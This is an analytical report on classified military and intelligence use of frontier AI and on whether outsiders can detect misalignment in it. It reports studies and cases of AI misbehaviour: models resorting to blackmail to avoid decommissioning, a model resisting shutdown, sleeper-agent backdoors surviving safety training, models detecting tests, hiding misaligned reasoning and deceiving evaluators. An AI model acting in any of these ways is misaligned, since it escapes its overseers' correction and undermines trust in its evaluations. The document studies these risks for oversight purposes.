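# Secret military and intelligence AI, and whether anyone outside can check it for misalignment

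## Secret AI work and the outside checks on civilian AI

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence to sort intelligence, plan operations, pick targets and break into computer networks, much of it in secret. More and more of this work runs on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. When one of these companies releases a model to the public, outsiders can test it, report its failures and read research on how it behaves. Most of them have no access to secret systems. It is therefore unclear whether anyone outside could tell if such a system had gone wrong, and whether governments' internal checks make up for the reduced outside scrutiny.

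### Classification and need to know

In the United States, an official with the right authority classifies information by judging that its release would harm national security. The level depends on the expected harm, with confidential for damage, secret for serious damage, and top secret for exceptionally grave damage. To read the material, a person needs a security clearance, which the government grants after a background investigation, and a need to know, which means that the person's work requires this particular material. An analyst with a top secret clearance who follows Russian submarines is not entitled to open a file on a tool for hacking Iranian networks, even if it has the same classification level as the submarine files.

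A special access programme limits who may know about it more tightly than its classification level alone requires. The agency that runs it keeps a list of the people it has admitted, and can hide the programme's purpose, and sometimes its existence, from everyone else. For anyone who hopes to check a secret AI system, being on that list matters more than holding a clearance. A government could employ a hundred AI experts with top secret clearances and still admit none of them to the programme whose model needs checking.

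The Pentagon ranks its cloud systems in a similar way, by impact level (IL). IL5 is for sensitive but unclassified data, IL6 is for information up to the secret level, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), and IL7 is above that. The step from IL5 to IL6 is easy to miss in a press release, but it matters because nobody can infer what runs at IL7 from a military chatbot that fills in travel forms at IL5.

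### Offensive AI

Offensive AI is AI built or adapted to attack, disrupt, deceive or target an adversary. In cyber operations, it might be a model that finds an unpatched flaw in the software on a foreign ministry's servers and writes the code to get in. Anthropic's Mythos, released in April 2026, has such skills. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* reports that Anthropic at first gave only around 40 organisations access because it considered the model's offensive abilities too dangerous for a wider release.

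The best-known American example of AI for targeting is the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that puts drone footage, satellite images and other intelligence on one screen so that officers can find and choose targets. It now includes commercial language models. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as saying that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, even faster.

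The same skill at finding software flaws can help a bank defend its own servers and an agency break into someone else's. Evidence that an agency has a capable model therefore does not establish that it uses the model for attacks, and much of the public evidence about secret cyber work shows little more than that an agency has such a model.

### Misalignment and unreliability

Militaries have long experience of testing weapons for failure. In 1991 a software error in the timing system of a Patriot missile battery let an Iraqi Scud through at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, and 28 American soldiers died. Engineers can look for errors of that kind because people write conventional software as explicit rules. A neural network has no such rules to read, because it learns from data and its behaviour depends on the combined effect of up to trillions of learned numbers.

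*Off Target*, a 2026 working paper by Caleb Withers and others for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, distinguishes ordinary unreliability from misalignment, in which a system pursues aims other than those its developers or operators intended. One of its examples is an agent that researchers trained to run an obstacle course and reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right end, and the agent reached it every time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran the course competently, but it ignored the coin and went to the right-hand edge. It had learned "go right" instead of "get the coin", and the two goals had led to the same behavior throughout training.

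More capability helps an unreliable system, but it can make a misaligned one worse. A targeting system that has learned to aim at the wrong things will get better at finding them as it improves. Tests may also miss the misalignment, because a system with the wrong aim behaves correctly as long as the test resembles its training. The errors tend to compound, because the system keeps working towards the same wrong end and may counteract attempts to correct it. War is a bad time to discover these problems, because the enemy is deliberately changing the conditions.

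The agent in the coin game had no concept of deception, so it hid nothing. Frontier models, by contrast, have the general capacity to recognise when their behaviour differs from what their developers want, and to conceal it, because developers train them on vast amounts of human writing about goals, strategy and deceit. It is less clear how much of this happens outside the laboratory. CNAS acknowledges that researchers have so far seen more severe misalignment in experiments than in deployed systems.

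The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office defines alignment as a measure of whether models represent human preferences or values, which is broader than whether they pursue the intended objective. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon accepts imperfect alignment as a smaller risk than moving too slowly, but does not define alignment. Readers therefore cannot tell whether it has decided to tolerate clumsy systems, systems that pursue the wrong objective, or both.

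### The outside checks on civilian models

Outside evaluation is testing by people who neither build nor use the system and do not answer to those who do. For example, Palisade Research tested xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, and CNAS cites its results as evidence that the model had a pronounced tendency to ignore instructions and resist shutdown. The case for having many such testers is that developers have a conflict of interest, and that one evaluator will often elicit a dangerous behaviour that another has missed. The US government also tests commercial models, through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and through a voluntary programme in which the National Security Agency (NSA) has a key role (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The NSA is an outsider to OpenAI, but it cannot be an outside evaluator of its own programmes.

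Incident reporting means telling a regulator or the public when an AI system behaves dangerously. It picks up failures that no tester thought to look for. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators, but the Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Much reporting is also informal, because millions of people use the public models and some of them post about strange behaviour they see.

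Published safety research lets outsiders learn about problems a developer has found and dispute its findings without anyone's permission. In June 2025 Anthropic described an experiment in which it placed leading models in a simulated company, with the power to read and send employees' emails. The models discovered that they faced decommissioning and that an executive was having an affair, and they regularly resorted to blackmail. Within the month the blogger nostalgebraist published a critique of the experiment, one of several objections that such scenarios were unrealistic. Later that year Anthropic disclosed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown awareness of a possible test over 80 percent of the time in some misalignment evaluations, up from less than 10 percent for its predecessor. Two outside researchers, Alexa Pan and Ryan Greenblatt, then argued publicly that this seriously undermined the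 evidence for the model's good behaviour.

The outside checks on civilian AI, with which secret work is being compared, are themselves weak in places. CNAS concedes that an outsider will struggle to judge whether a developer's alignment work is adequate, and companies can still choose what to publish and how much access to give.

### Models that agencies use in secret

Outsiders' knowledge of classified AI comes from press releases, leaks, a senator's letters and one lawsuit, and nearly all of it concerns the United States. Reports of "secret AI" conflate two situations that raise different concerns. In the first, an agency secretly runs an unmodified commercial model on a classified network. Outsiders may already have tested the same weights (the learned numbers that determine the model's behaviour), but the model will encounter prompts, tools and data that they never tried. In the second,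 someone secretly trains or alters a model, so the weights are new and no outsider has tested them.

Most of the public record is about how the AI is used. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, for prototypes with applications from logistics to "warfighting". The Intercept, a news site, sued for the paperwork and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the prototypes became the basis of the tools that now run on the Pentagon's classified networks.

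The Pentagon made the larger move on 1 May 2026, when it announced that eight companies would deploy their AI on its classified networks at IL6 and IL7. They are Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. The press release, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department is the War Department), disclosed no terms beyond "lawful operational use". As evidence that its AI programme was working, the department gave the number of staff who had used its GenAI.mil platform, 1.3 million.

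In a July letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the department had given neither Congress nor the public any meaningful detail on how it planned to use the tools or what testing and safeguards it had in place. She asked how it checks the accuracy of AI-generated targeting information and what internal testing it does to compare different companies' models. Warren is a critic of the administration and of the war in Iran, so she was unlikely to judge the department generously, but the May press release does contain nothing on testing.

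Anthropic was not among the eight because it had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes and had designated the company a supply chain risk. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that a federal judge ruled the designation illegal in August. A second case was still pending in September, when Michael said about 90% of classified work had already moved to other companies' models.

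A separate effort covers the most secret networks. General Joshua Rudd leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, the military command for operations in computer networks. In 2026 he set up a joint task force to work out how the two organisations can safely run commercial models on their "high-side" systems, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, which relays a Politico story with three anonymous sources. The NSA's AI Security Center is to supply most of the technical expertise, and a Cyber Command officer will lead the task force. "Safely" could mean protecting secrets, keeping intruders out or preventing the model itself from misbehaving, and a team could do the first two well without attempting the third.

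Some of this work is openly defensive. In October 2026 Army Cyber Command's Task Force Lexington had "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team of AI agents, with roles such as network analyst, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). But a month earlier, *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that officials had previewed a strategy built around offensive operations, AI adoption and closer ties to industry.

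The NSA's use of Mythos is the closest the public has come to seeing offensive AI inside an intelligence agency, but accounts of that use differ. Axios, citing two sources, first reported that the agency had the model, but could not establish how the agency was using it. Other organisations with access were mostly scanning their own systems for vulnerabilities. In June the Financial Times reported more detail, and two articles based on its report differ on whether offensive use had begun. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* says the agency was already using Mythos for offensive operations, with about half a dozen Anthropic engineers on site to adapt the model and support its use. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* says the NSA first used it on its own systems, then looked for vulnerabilities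 in Microsoft's, and had only begun exploring offensive uses. Later that month, parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*.

### Models that someone trains or alters in secret

Reports say that Anthropic's engineers at the NSA are "adapting" the model, but not whether this includes further training, which would change its weights. The engineers may only be writing instructions and connecting tools around an unchanged model, in which case the published test results for Mythos still have some bearing on what the agency runs. If they are retraining it, those results describe a different model.

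The same doubt applies to the military versions of commercial chatbots, though they are less secret. In August 2026 the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil and a version of Grok to GenAI.mil, both cleared for IL5 and so for unclassified work only. It described ChatGPT Mil as "tailored to warfighter needs", which could mean anything from a changed interface to a new model. Fortune (2026) reported that ChatGPT Mil keeps its data inside the military environment and that OpenAI does not train on them. This sensibly protects military data, but it probably also removes one of the usual ways a company learns that its model is misbehaving.

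In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) found a clause in a Pentagon contract document that sought a special OpenAI model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that it rejected this language and that the signed contract does not contain it. However, The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then hours later told the reporters to disregard the confirmation. OpenAI's denial is detailed and may well be right, but the company itself says the Pentagon proposed the clause, so there is little dispute that the Pentagon wanted such a model. Civilian safety testers measure refusals, among other behaviours, and a model trained not to make most of those refusals is no longer the model they tested.

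The clearest case of secret alteration is, as far as the public knows, still a plan. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2026, citing a defence official, that the Pentagon was discussing secure facilities in which AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. Models on classified networks had already been analysing targets in Iran, but they only used secret material to answer questions and were not trained on it. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, a copy of a company's model would be trained inside an accredited data centre. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see them only in rare cases and with a clearance. The Pentagon meant to try the method first on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. Earlier contracts had allowed training for older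 computer vision models, which recognise objects in pictures, but the new plan would put information from surveillance reports and battlefield assessments into the weights of a general-purpose language model.

Such a model would differ from anything outsiders have tested, and some evidence suggests that testing the finished product would not be enough. Anthropic researchers trained "sleeper agent" models to behave normally until a particular trigger appeared, and then harmfully. The models passed standard safety evaluations, and the hidden behaviour survived further safety training. CNAS concludes that for high-stakes uses, a buyer needs to understand what happened during training as well as what the model does in tests. Because Anthropic planted the behaviour on purpose, the experiment does not show how often training on military data would produce anything similar by accident. It does mean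 that the training record is among the most useful things a reviewer could ask for, and for a model trained on classified data, that record is secret too.

### China and Britain

Even less is publicly known about secret AI work outside the United States. CNAS says that China's People's Liberation Army has been looking to integrate the country's large language models across its command and intelligence infrastructure. It cites a study of Chinese views on military AI, a colleague's testimony and a 2025 paper on the use of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in military and police systems. This is evidence of interest and some adoption, but it does not establish which models the Chinese military relies on, whether it trains them on secret data, or who, if anyone, tests them for misalignment. According to Axios, the NSA's British counterparts have said that they have access to Mythos through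 Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. That confirms access, but not what the agencies do with the model or whether anyone has altered it for them.

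## The case that secrecy creates a blind spot

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, fears that agencies using AI in secret will break the law or blunder, and that nobody will be able to show it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, fears that a small group will train a superhuman AI in secret and wrongly conclude that it is safe. Neither writes mainly about hacking models inside intelligence agencies, but the case that secret military AI is a blind spot for misalignment relies on parts of both arguments.

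### The double black box

Engineers call a system a black box if they can see its inputs and outputs but not what happens in between. In an essay for Just Security, a law and policy site, Deeks calls the use of neural networks in national security decisions a double black box, because classification hides the decisions from most of the people who might object, and a network's own programmers usually cannot tell why it gave a particular answer. The combination makes it harder for outsiders to check the agency, and even the officials who make the decisions "cannot fully understand how they are made".

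She argues that these officials have the same biases as everyone else, and that secrecy can make those biases worse by keeping out people who would disagree. She does not accuse the officials of bad intent or incompetence. She is concerned with whether the government obeys the law, decides competently, holds someone responsible for errors and gives reasons for what it does. The public cannot see any of this when the work is secret, so it relies on a few insiders and overseers, and AI makes their job harder.

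*Losing public law values*, the Miller Center's excerpt from Deeks's 2025 book *The Double Black Box*, describes how AI could make it harder for agencies' own lawyers to check operations. A lawyer who doubts a proposed operation can ask the official behind it what he relied on and why, but it is much harder to find out which factors an algorithm weighed. The lawyer may also be unable to trace the training data, especially if a contractor trained the model, and so may not know whether an agency collected some of it without a required warrant. Even before AI, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence misunderstood how some NSA surveillance tools worked and misdescribed them to the court that supervises foreign intelligence surveillance. Deeks expects neural networks to make such errors common.

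Members of Congress depend on what the executive branch tells them, as Deeks said in a lecture that Handrinos (2026) describes in *Accountability Within the Double Black Box*. Even committees with access to highly classified programmes have struggled to understand the technically complex ones. In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book, Faiza Patel (2025) of the Brennan Center, a legal think tank, explains that legislators may never learn that an AI tool produced an important intelligence report, or that an autonomous system contributed to civilian deaths, so they may not know which incidents to investigate. They may also not be keen to find out, since both parties see AI as the key to winning a new cold war with China.

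Courts hear only the cases that someone brings, and a person who never learns that an algorithm picked him out has no reason to sue. In national security cases, judges usually defer to the executive. Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside departments, are better placed because they can get clearances. But they normally reconstruct a bad decision from memos, emails and interviews. If the decision was based on a model's advice, those may show only that the official followed it. Patel adds that agencies' privacy and civil liberties offices, which are also supposed to oversee AI, have historically lacked the access and resources to do so.

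The officials in charge may not understand the systems much better. Staff of the National Security Commission on AI, an expert group that Congress created, interviewed many who would "freely admit they do not understand basic AI concepts". Deeks argues that if only a handful of people in a programme can judge a model's quality, groupthink becomes more likely when they decide whether to use it. Blame also becomes harder to assign, a problem she calls "double unaccountability". After an American drone strike kills civilians, outsiders often cannot tell whether the Defense Department or the CIA carried it out. If an algorithm caused the error, an investigator who identifies the agency must still decide whether to blame the operator, the agency's engineers or the contractor who trained the system.

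Deeks says that secrecy and opacity compound each other, though she mostly shows this by listing difficulties. There is good reason to think she is right, because each makes it harder to cope with the other. People can learn how an opaque system behaves by experimenting on it, even if they don't understand its insides. Millions of users try out a public chatbot, and researchers can feed it thousands of odd prompts. This works best with a great many experimenters, which secrecy rules out. For a secret programme, people instead rely on a few trusted inspectors, who read the files and ask officials to explain themselves. But inspection works best when someone can give the reasons for a decision, and with a neural network often nobody can.

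Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and an inspector with access could read it. But CNAS warns that training a model not to express misaligned thoughts in this reasoning may only hide the problem.

Leaks have sometimes exposed what official overseers missed, and Deeks suspects that AI will weaken this check too. Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI, wrote *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) in a personal capacity about the company's deal with the Pentagon. He imagines a bureaucracy of AI agents that would not leak, blow the whistle or disobey an illegal order. He thinks classification makes abuse of AI "much harder to detect", and points out that the public might never have heard of the NSA's overreach without Edward Snowden. Agencies have a safety reason to want agents that would not blow the whistle, since CNAS lists inappropriate whistleblowing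 among the things a misaligned model might do.

### From unlawful use to misalignment

Deeks and Barak both worry about what people will do with AI. In Deeks's most alarming example, two countries' autonomous cyber tools clash, and the clash escalates into armed conflict without any human having decided on it. Both tools might be doing exactly what their developers intended. A perfectly aligned model can also carry out an illegal surveillance order, and legal reviews can miss a misaligned model because it has done nothing illegal so far.

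The double black box argument applies to misalignment only if a secret system could have learned the wrong aim without anyone noticing, and if the people whom secrecy keeps out would have had a chance of noticing. Deeks's overseers are little help with this, because a senator, a judge or an agency lawyer could have complete access to a model's weights and learn nothing about its goals. Finding out takes machine learning researchers with the time and permission to run experiments.

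*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) says that AI researchers have had little say in military AI. Defence officials led early efforts at regulation with limited technical input, even though militaries around the world say they lack the AI expertise to keep their rules up to date. The paper also warns that the rush to militarise general-purpose models encourages premature deployment, especially in closed or classified settings. Its authors, mostly from Harvard and the US Army War College, are AI and military researchers who argue that AI researchers should have more influence, so they have some stake in these conclusions.

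Their examples are mostly of unreliability, such as a targeting model that learned from forest scenes and misidentifies vehicles in a desert, or commanders who defer to bad advice from a planning system. They also discuss lethal autonomous weapons rather than cyber operations. But finding a misaligned system would require the same missing experts.

### Training AGI in secret

Kokotajlo's argument is about misalignment from the start. He made it in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group he leads. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task.

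He writes about companies as well as states. In his scenario, a company reaches AGI first and keeps it secret for some months, fearing a public backlash, faster competitors or an order to stop. He guessed that companies already tended to announce a new capability three to nine months after it first appeared. He predicts that the company's leaders would tell the White House even if their motives were bad. A whistleblower could alarm a president who didn't know about the project into shutting it down, but a president who already knew would see the whistleblower as a traitor.

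As a result, Kokotajlo says, "only a few dozen people" would be responsible for aligning the system and working out whether they had succeeded. He means teams like OpenAI's Preparedness group, which assesses dangerous capabilities, or its disbanded Superalignment group. An equally small number of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. For example, they would have to judge whether a system that seems well behaved might be pretending. They would also have to decide whether to try a redesign that might let the team monitor the system's thoughts, but would take time and money, make the system less powerful and might not work. The White House would hesitate to consult many outside experts on these decisions, because each of them could leak.

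Small expert groups sometimes handle frightening questions competently. During the Manhattan Project, the secret American effort to build the atomic bomb, some physicists worried that the first test would ignite the atmosphere. They did calculations, argued and concluded that it was safe. Kokotajlo expects similar arguments inside an AGI project, "only with fewer calculations and more speculation", because nobody has laws of cognition that predict which goals a training process will produce. He notes that SpaceX's Starship kept blowing up even though rocket engineers have laws of physics to work with, and those engineers could at least tell from the explosions that something was wrong.

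The most important step in Kokotajlo's argument is to separate alignment failures that the system tries to stop people from noticing and fixing from those it does not. A small team can deal with the second kind as an engineer deals with a failed launch. But if a system more capable than its makers has wide access and is hiding its failure, a single case could be catastrophic. Kokotajlo expects rushed development to produce at least a few such cases. He thinks the most likely outcome is a misaligned superhuman system that its makers believe is aligned.

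He also gives odds for different kinds of misalignment, but they deserve little weight, and his qualitative argument does not depend on them. He says he is only guessing, the odds add up to 95%, and the largest, 35%, is for a "Type 0" that he never defines.

Kokotajlo proposes that companies let at least ten thousand outside researchers use every model they still run internally, under heavy monitoring. Companies would also publish a safety case, a written argument for why the system does not endanger the public, and let their own employees criticise it openly. He thinks this would put "10x-1000x more brainpower" into checking the safety case, looking for misalignment and using the newest models for alignment research. The small group would still make the final decisions, but it would hear a wider range of objections first. That estimate refers to the number of people looking, however, and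 he gives no evidence of how many more problems they would find.

Secrecy worries Kokotajlo even if the AI turns out to be aligned, because the same few people would then control it. They could use it to take over the US government, or they might ask it how to avoid prosecution for reckless decisions they had made along the way. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on the systems that companies run internally, also warns that humans could lose control of an advanced system and that those with access to it could concentrate power undetected. One reader of Kokotajlo's essay replied that openness would not solve the power problem, because whoever sets the AI's goals holds the power, and informing the president, for example, would only hand it to him.

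Unlike the system in Kokotajlo's scenario, the models that military and intelligence agencies use today are not AGI by his definition. Classified programmes can also stay secret for decades, compared with months for the company in his account. The few dozen people he worries about would include some of the world's leading alignment researchers, while an agency adapting a model on its own might have none. His claims about small groups and hidden failures seem to apply to agencies at least as strongly as to companies, but his claim that the system could outwit the people checking it is more speculative for the models agencies use now.

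### Would openness help rivals?

Kokotajlo used to object that openness would speed up rivals. He thought that publicity about AGI would set off a race, and that whoever cut corners on safety would win. He now believes that the race is happening anyway and that the Chinese government will find out what American companies are doing whether or not the American public does. He cites the Manhattan Project as a precedent, writing that "Stalin was more informed about the Manhattan project than Congress." The project "worked hard to stay hidden from Congress", partly for fear of losing its funding.

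This is a good point about who secrecy leaves uninformed, although the War Department did tell a few congressional leaders in 1944. It is a weaker reply to the objection, because Soviet spies stole designs that helped the Soviet Union build the bomb it tested in 1949. The episode suggests that secrets leak, and that leaks can help a rival a good deal. Kokotajlo answers that outsiders need less information than a spy would want. He would publish what the systems can do and the case for their safety, but keep the weights secret. He thinks project leaders and officials will exaggerate how much even this would give away.

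Readers questioned this in the comments under *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers often debate. One pointed out that American companies do not spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so disclosure could tell competitors things they don't already know. Internal test scores, access to models and employees' talk could show them which research directions work, help them raise money and let them train their own models on the leader's outputs. The reader thought the disagreement might come down to how much this would speed competitors up.

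Another commenter answered that such drawbacks explain why no company would open up on its own, but that a rule for everyone raises a different question, whether companies would spend more on safety if their competitors were further behind. This commenter also suspected that investors and people in the industry already know most of what is going on, while the public has no credible source and can dismiss it all as hype. The sceptical reader had also worried about misuse, but came to accept that monitoring could work if each researcher had limited use of the model and humans audited about 0.1% of the transcripts. Nobody in the exchange estimated the speed-up.

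Kokotajlo's reply is a weaker argument for openness about an offensive cyber tool. Telling China that an American model can find software flaws would reveal little it could not have guessed. But if China learned which flaws the model had found in Chinese networks, it could fix them, and the tool would lose much of its value.

Kokotajlo says that he is not confident in his argument, and that he is less confident still in any particular policy.

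### The argument in five premises

Neither Deeks nor Kokotajlo sets out a complete argument about misalignment in secret military AI, but their points fit together into one:

1. Armed forces and intelligence agencies build or adapt capable offensive AI in secret.
2. The outside checks on civilian AI do not reach it.
3. The checks inside government are too weak to replace them.
4. Such systems may be misaligned in ways that are hard to see.
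5. Outsiders would catch some of what insiders miss.

If all five premises are true, some misaligned systems stay in use because secrecy prevents outsiders from catching them. Premises 1 to 3 are mainly about law and institutions, so someone with enough access to documents and officials could settle them. Premise 4 is about AI, and only experiments and experience with real systems can settle it. Premise 5 is about both, because it depends on how misalignment appears and on what insiders and outsiders can each do.

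Agencies almost certainly use capable AI for offensive work. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude through the Maven system in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. It is less clear how much AI agencies build or alter themselves. If they ran only unmodified commercial models, which outsiders can test, the blind spot would be limited to the tools, data and instructions that agencies add.

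The second premise holds only in part. National security exemptions, such as the one in the EU's AI Act, free agencies from mandatory outside checks but do not forbid them from inviting outside testers. If outsiders do get access to the systems that matter, the argument fails, however weak the internal checks are.

Some evidence supports the claim that internal checks are too weak. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026. According to Deeks, the only substantive rules on how the executive branch develops and uses national security AI are those it has imposed on itself. LawAI, a legal research group, argues in a commentary that it is unwise to rely on the executive's good faith, though it concedes that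 Congress cannot specify every design choice in advance. None of this shows how capable the NSA's own testers are. If they are very good, secrecy may deprive the public of its say without making the systems less safe, but outsiders would have trouble confirming that, which is also Deeks's complaint.

Small experiments have established that misalignment can be hard to see. In one that CNAS describes, researchers used human feedback to train a robotic arm to grasp objects, and the arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. Nobody has shown publicly that anything comparable has happened in a classified system. A Lawfare article on Anthropic's blackmail experiments argues that such behaviour matters most in places like intelligence agencies, where models help interpret information, though it grants that a classified model probably will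 not blackmail an official. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) places misaligned models in the same category of threat as untrustworthy employees. Offensive work might itself make misalignment more likely, if training a model to deceive and break into systems makes it behave worse elsewhere. If the fourth premise is false, secret systems could still be unreliable or unlawful, and Deeks's case would still hold, but there would be no hidden misalignment for outsiders to find.

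The support for the last premise, that outsiders would find problems insiders miss, is mostly general. CNAS says that some evaluators catch methodological flaws that others miss, and Deeks says that people with different missions help to correct insiders' biases. If any of the other premises is false, there is less reason to worry about secrecy. But if this one is false, the systems are just as dangerous, and letting outsiders in would give away secrets without improving safety. The government would then have to wait for better methods of detecting misalignment or keep the systems out of high-stakes work.

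The last two premises are also in tension. The better a model hides its aims, the more reason there is to worry about it, but the less likely ten thousand researchers are to find what a few dozen missed. Secrecy is the problem only if the misalignment is one that a small cleared team would miss but a larger or more varied group would find.

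## The case for keeping the checks inside government

People can accept that outsiders might catch faults that insiders miss and still oppose letting them check secret AI systems. Officials rarely defend this view at length. Their reasons appear in presidential orders, a Pentagon strategy, speeches and research plans, and one of the clearest statements comes from a critic. The reasons amount to four arguments: publishing test results helps the enemy, inside testers see more than outsiders could, people die while waiting for outside review, and armed forces already want weapons that obey.

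### Publishing results could help the enemy

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which tells agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The text in the Federal Register lets officials share the results with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, thinks the order weakens accountability. But in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026), she grants that there is a reason for the secrecy, since adversaries who could study the test could work out which attacks the government can and cannot detect.

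The general rules on secrecy follow the same reasoning. The executive order on classification, available from GovInfo, lets officials keep information about weapons systems and military operations secret. FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 1* lists another category, the "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems" that matter to national security. A test report on an offensive model would probably describe both its vulnerabilities and its capabilities.

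Suppose an agency tests a hacking model on the type of controller that runs a rival's power grid. The model takes over the controller in 14 of 20 attempts by exploiting a flaw in how the controller accepts remote updates. In two attempts, it also breaks into machines that the testers had told it to leave alone. If the agency published all this, the rival would fix the update system and search its records for past break-ins. Leaving out the flaw would not help much, because the rival's engineers would still know which product to examine and could use their own AI models to find the flaw. The agency would have to leave out the product as well. It might also have to leave out the success rate, since the rival could infer from a fall from 14 to 3 the next year that its latest repairs had worked.

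Information about the two disobedient attempts is easier to publish. The agency could reveal that the model broke its instructions in two attempts out of 20, whether it tried to hide this, and who reviewed the result. None of that would help anyone defend a power grid. But the agency would have to keep secret why the model disobeyed, because a rival could exploit it. If the report explained that the model stops work whenever it suspects a test, for instance, the rival could make its real network look like a test.

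Anthropic has had to make similar choices about what to publish. When it described Mythos Preview, the first version of Mythos, it withheld the details of more than 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found because nobody had patched them yet. The results it did publish included 181 usable attacks that Mythos had built from flaws in the Firefox browser, compared with two for Anthropic's previous flagship model. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* describes the restricted release as the kind of responsible disclosure that security researchers have long urged.

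Anthropic also has a public dashboard that counts the flaws it has reported and lists hashes for flaws whose details are still secret. A hash is a short string calculated from a document. It reveals practically nothing about the contents, but once the document is public, anyone can check that it matches the hash the company posted earlier. Anthropic can release the details later because it wants people to fix the flaws. An agency that uses a flaw to attack a network wants it to stay unfixed, so the agency may be unable to release any details until the attack has stopped working.

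However, secrecy can also hide failures. An official could classify a report that a model disobeyed its testers under "vulnerabilities or capabilities", as readily as a report that it worked. The classification order forbids officials to classify information to conceal errors or prevent embarrassment, but an outsider who suspects them of doing so cannot read the report to check. Hickok points out that Executive Order 14409 does not require even an unclassified summary for Congress, and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress.

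The secrecy has also spread to civilian work. Officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. They reportedly feared people would misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in a letter to the White House (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He praised the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise" and supported the effort to secure critical systems, but asked the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". CAISI's earlier reports had described security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so American businesses could avoid them.

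The danger of disclosure is a good reason to hide targets, techniques and whatever makes a model go wrong, but a much weaker reason to hide whether anyone checked a model or how often it disobeyed.

### Inside testers can see more

Outside researchers who want to test a hacking model usually have to build a network for it to attack, but the NSA can use real ones. DiMolfetta reports that officials told the New York Times the agency was using Mythos experimentally to test the defences of US military networks, and to see how well it could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Few universities could get permission to run such tests on US military networks, and none could get it for the foreign ones.

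A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use, so realism matters when testing for misalignment. CNAS recommends building test environments that closely copy national security systems, as militaries already do for cyber training. It also says there has been little research into whether military settings make models more likely to misbehave. People who know those settings are best placed to find out. They can give the model real file names, plausible orders and the clutter of a working network, whereas the model might recognise an outsider's imitation as a test.

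The government is trying to build on this advantage. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to plan an AI test range for national security work, if funds allow, and to submit standard methods for testing AI within 120 days. CAISI arranged to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in classified environments, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). CAISI can draw on a testing group with staff from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the NSA, as *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* describes. A specialist in nuclear weapons or foreign malware can recognise a dangerous answer that a machine learning researcher would miss.

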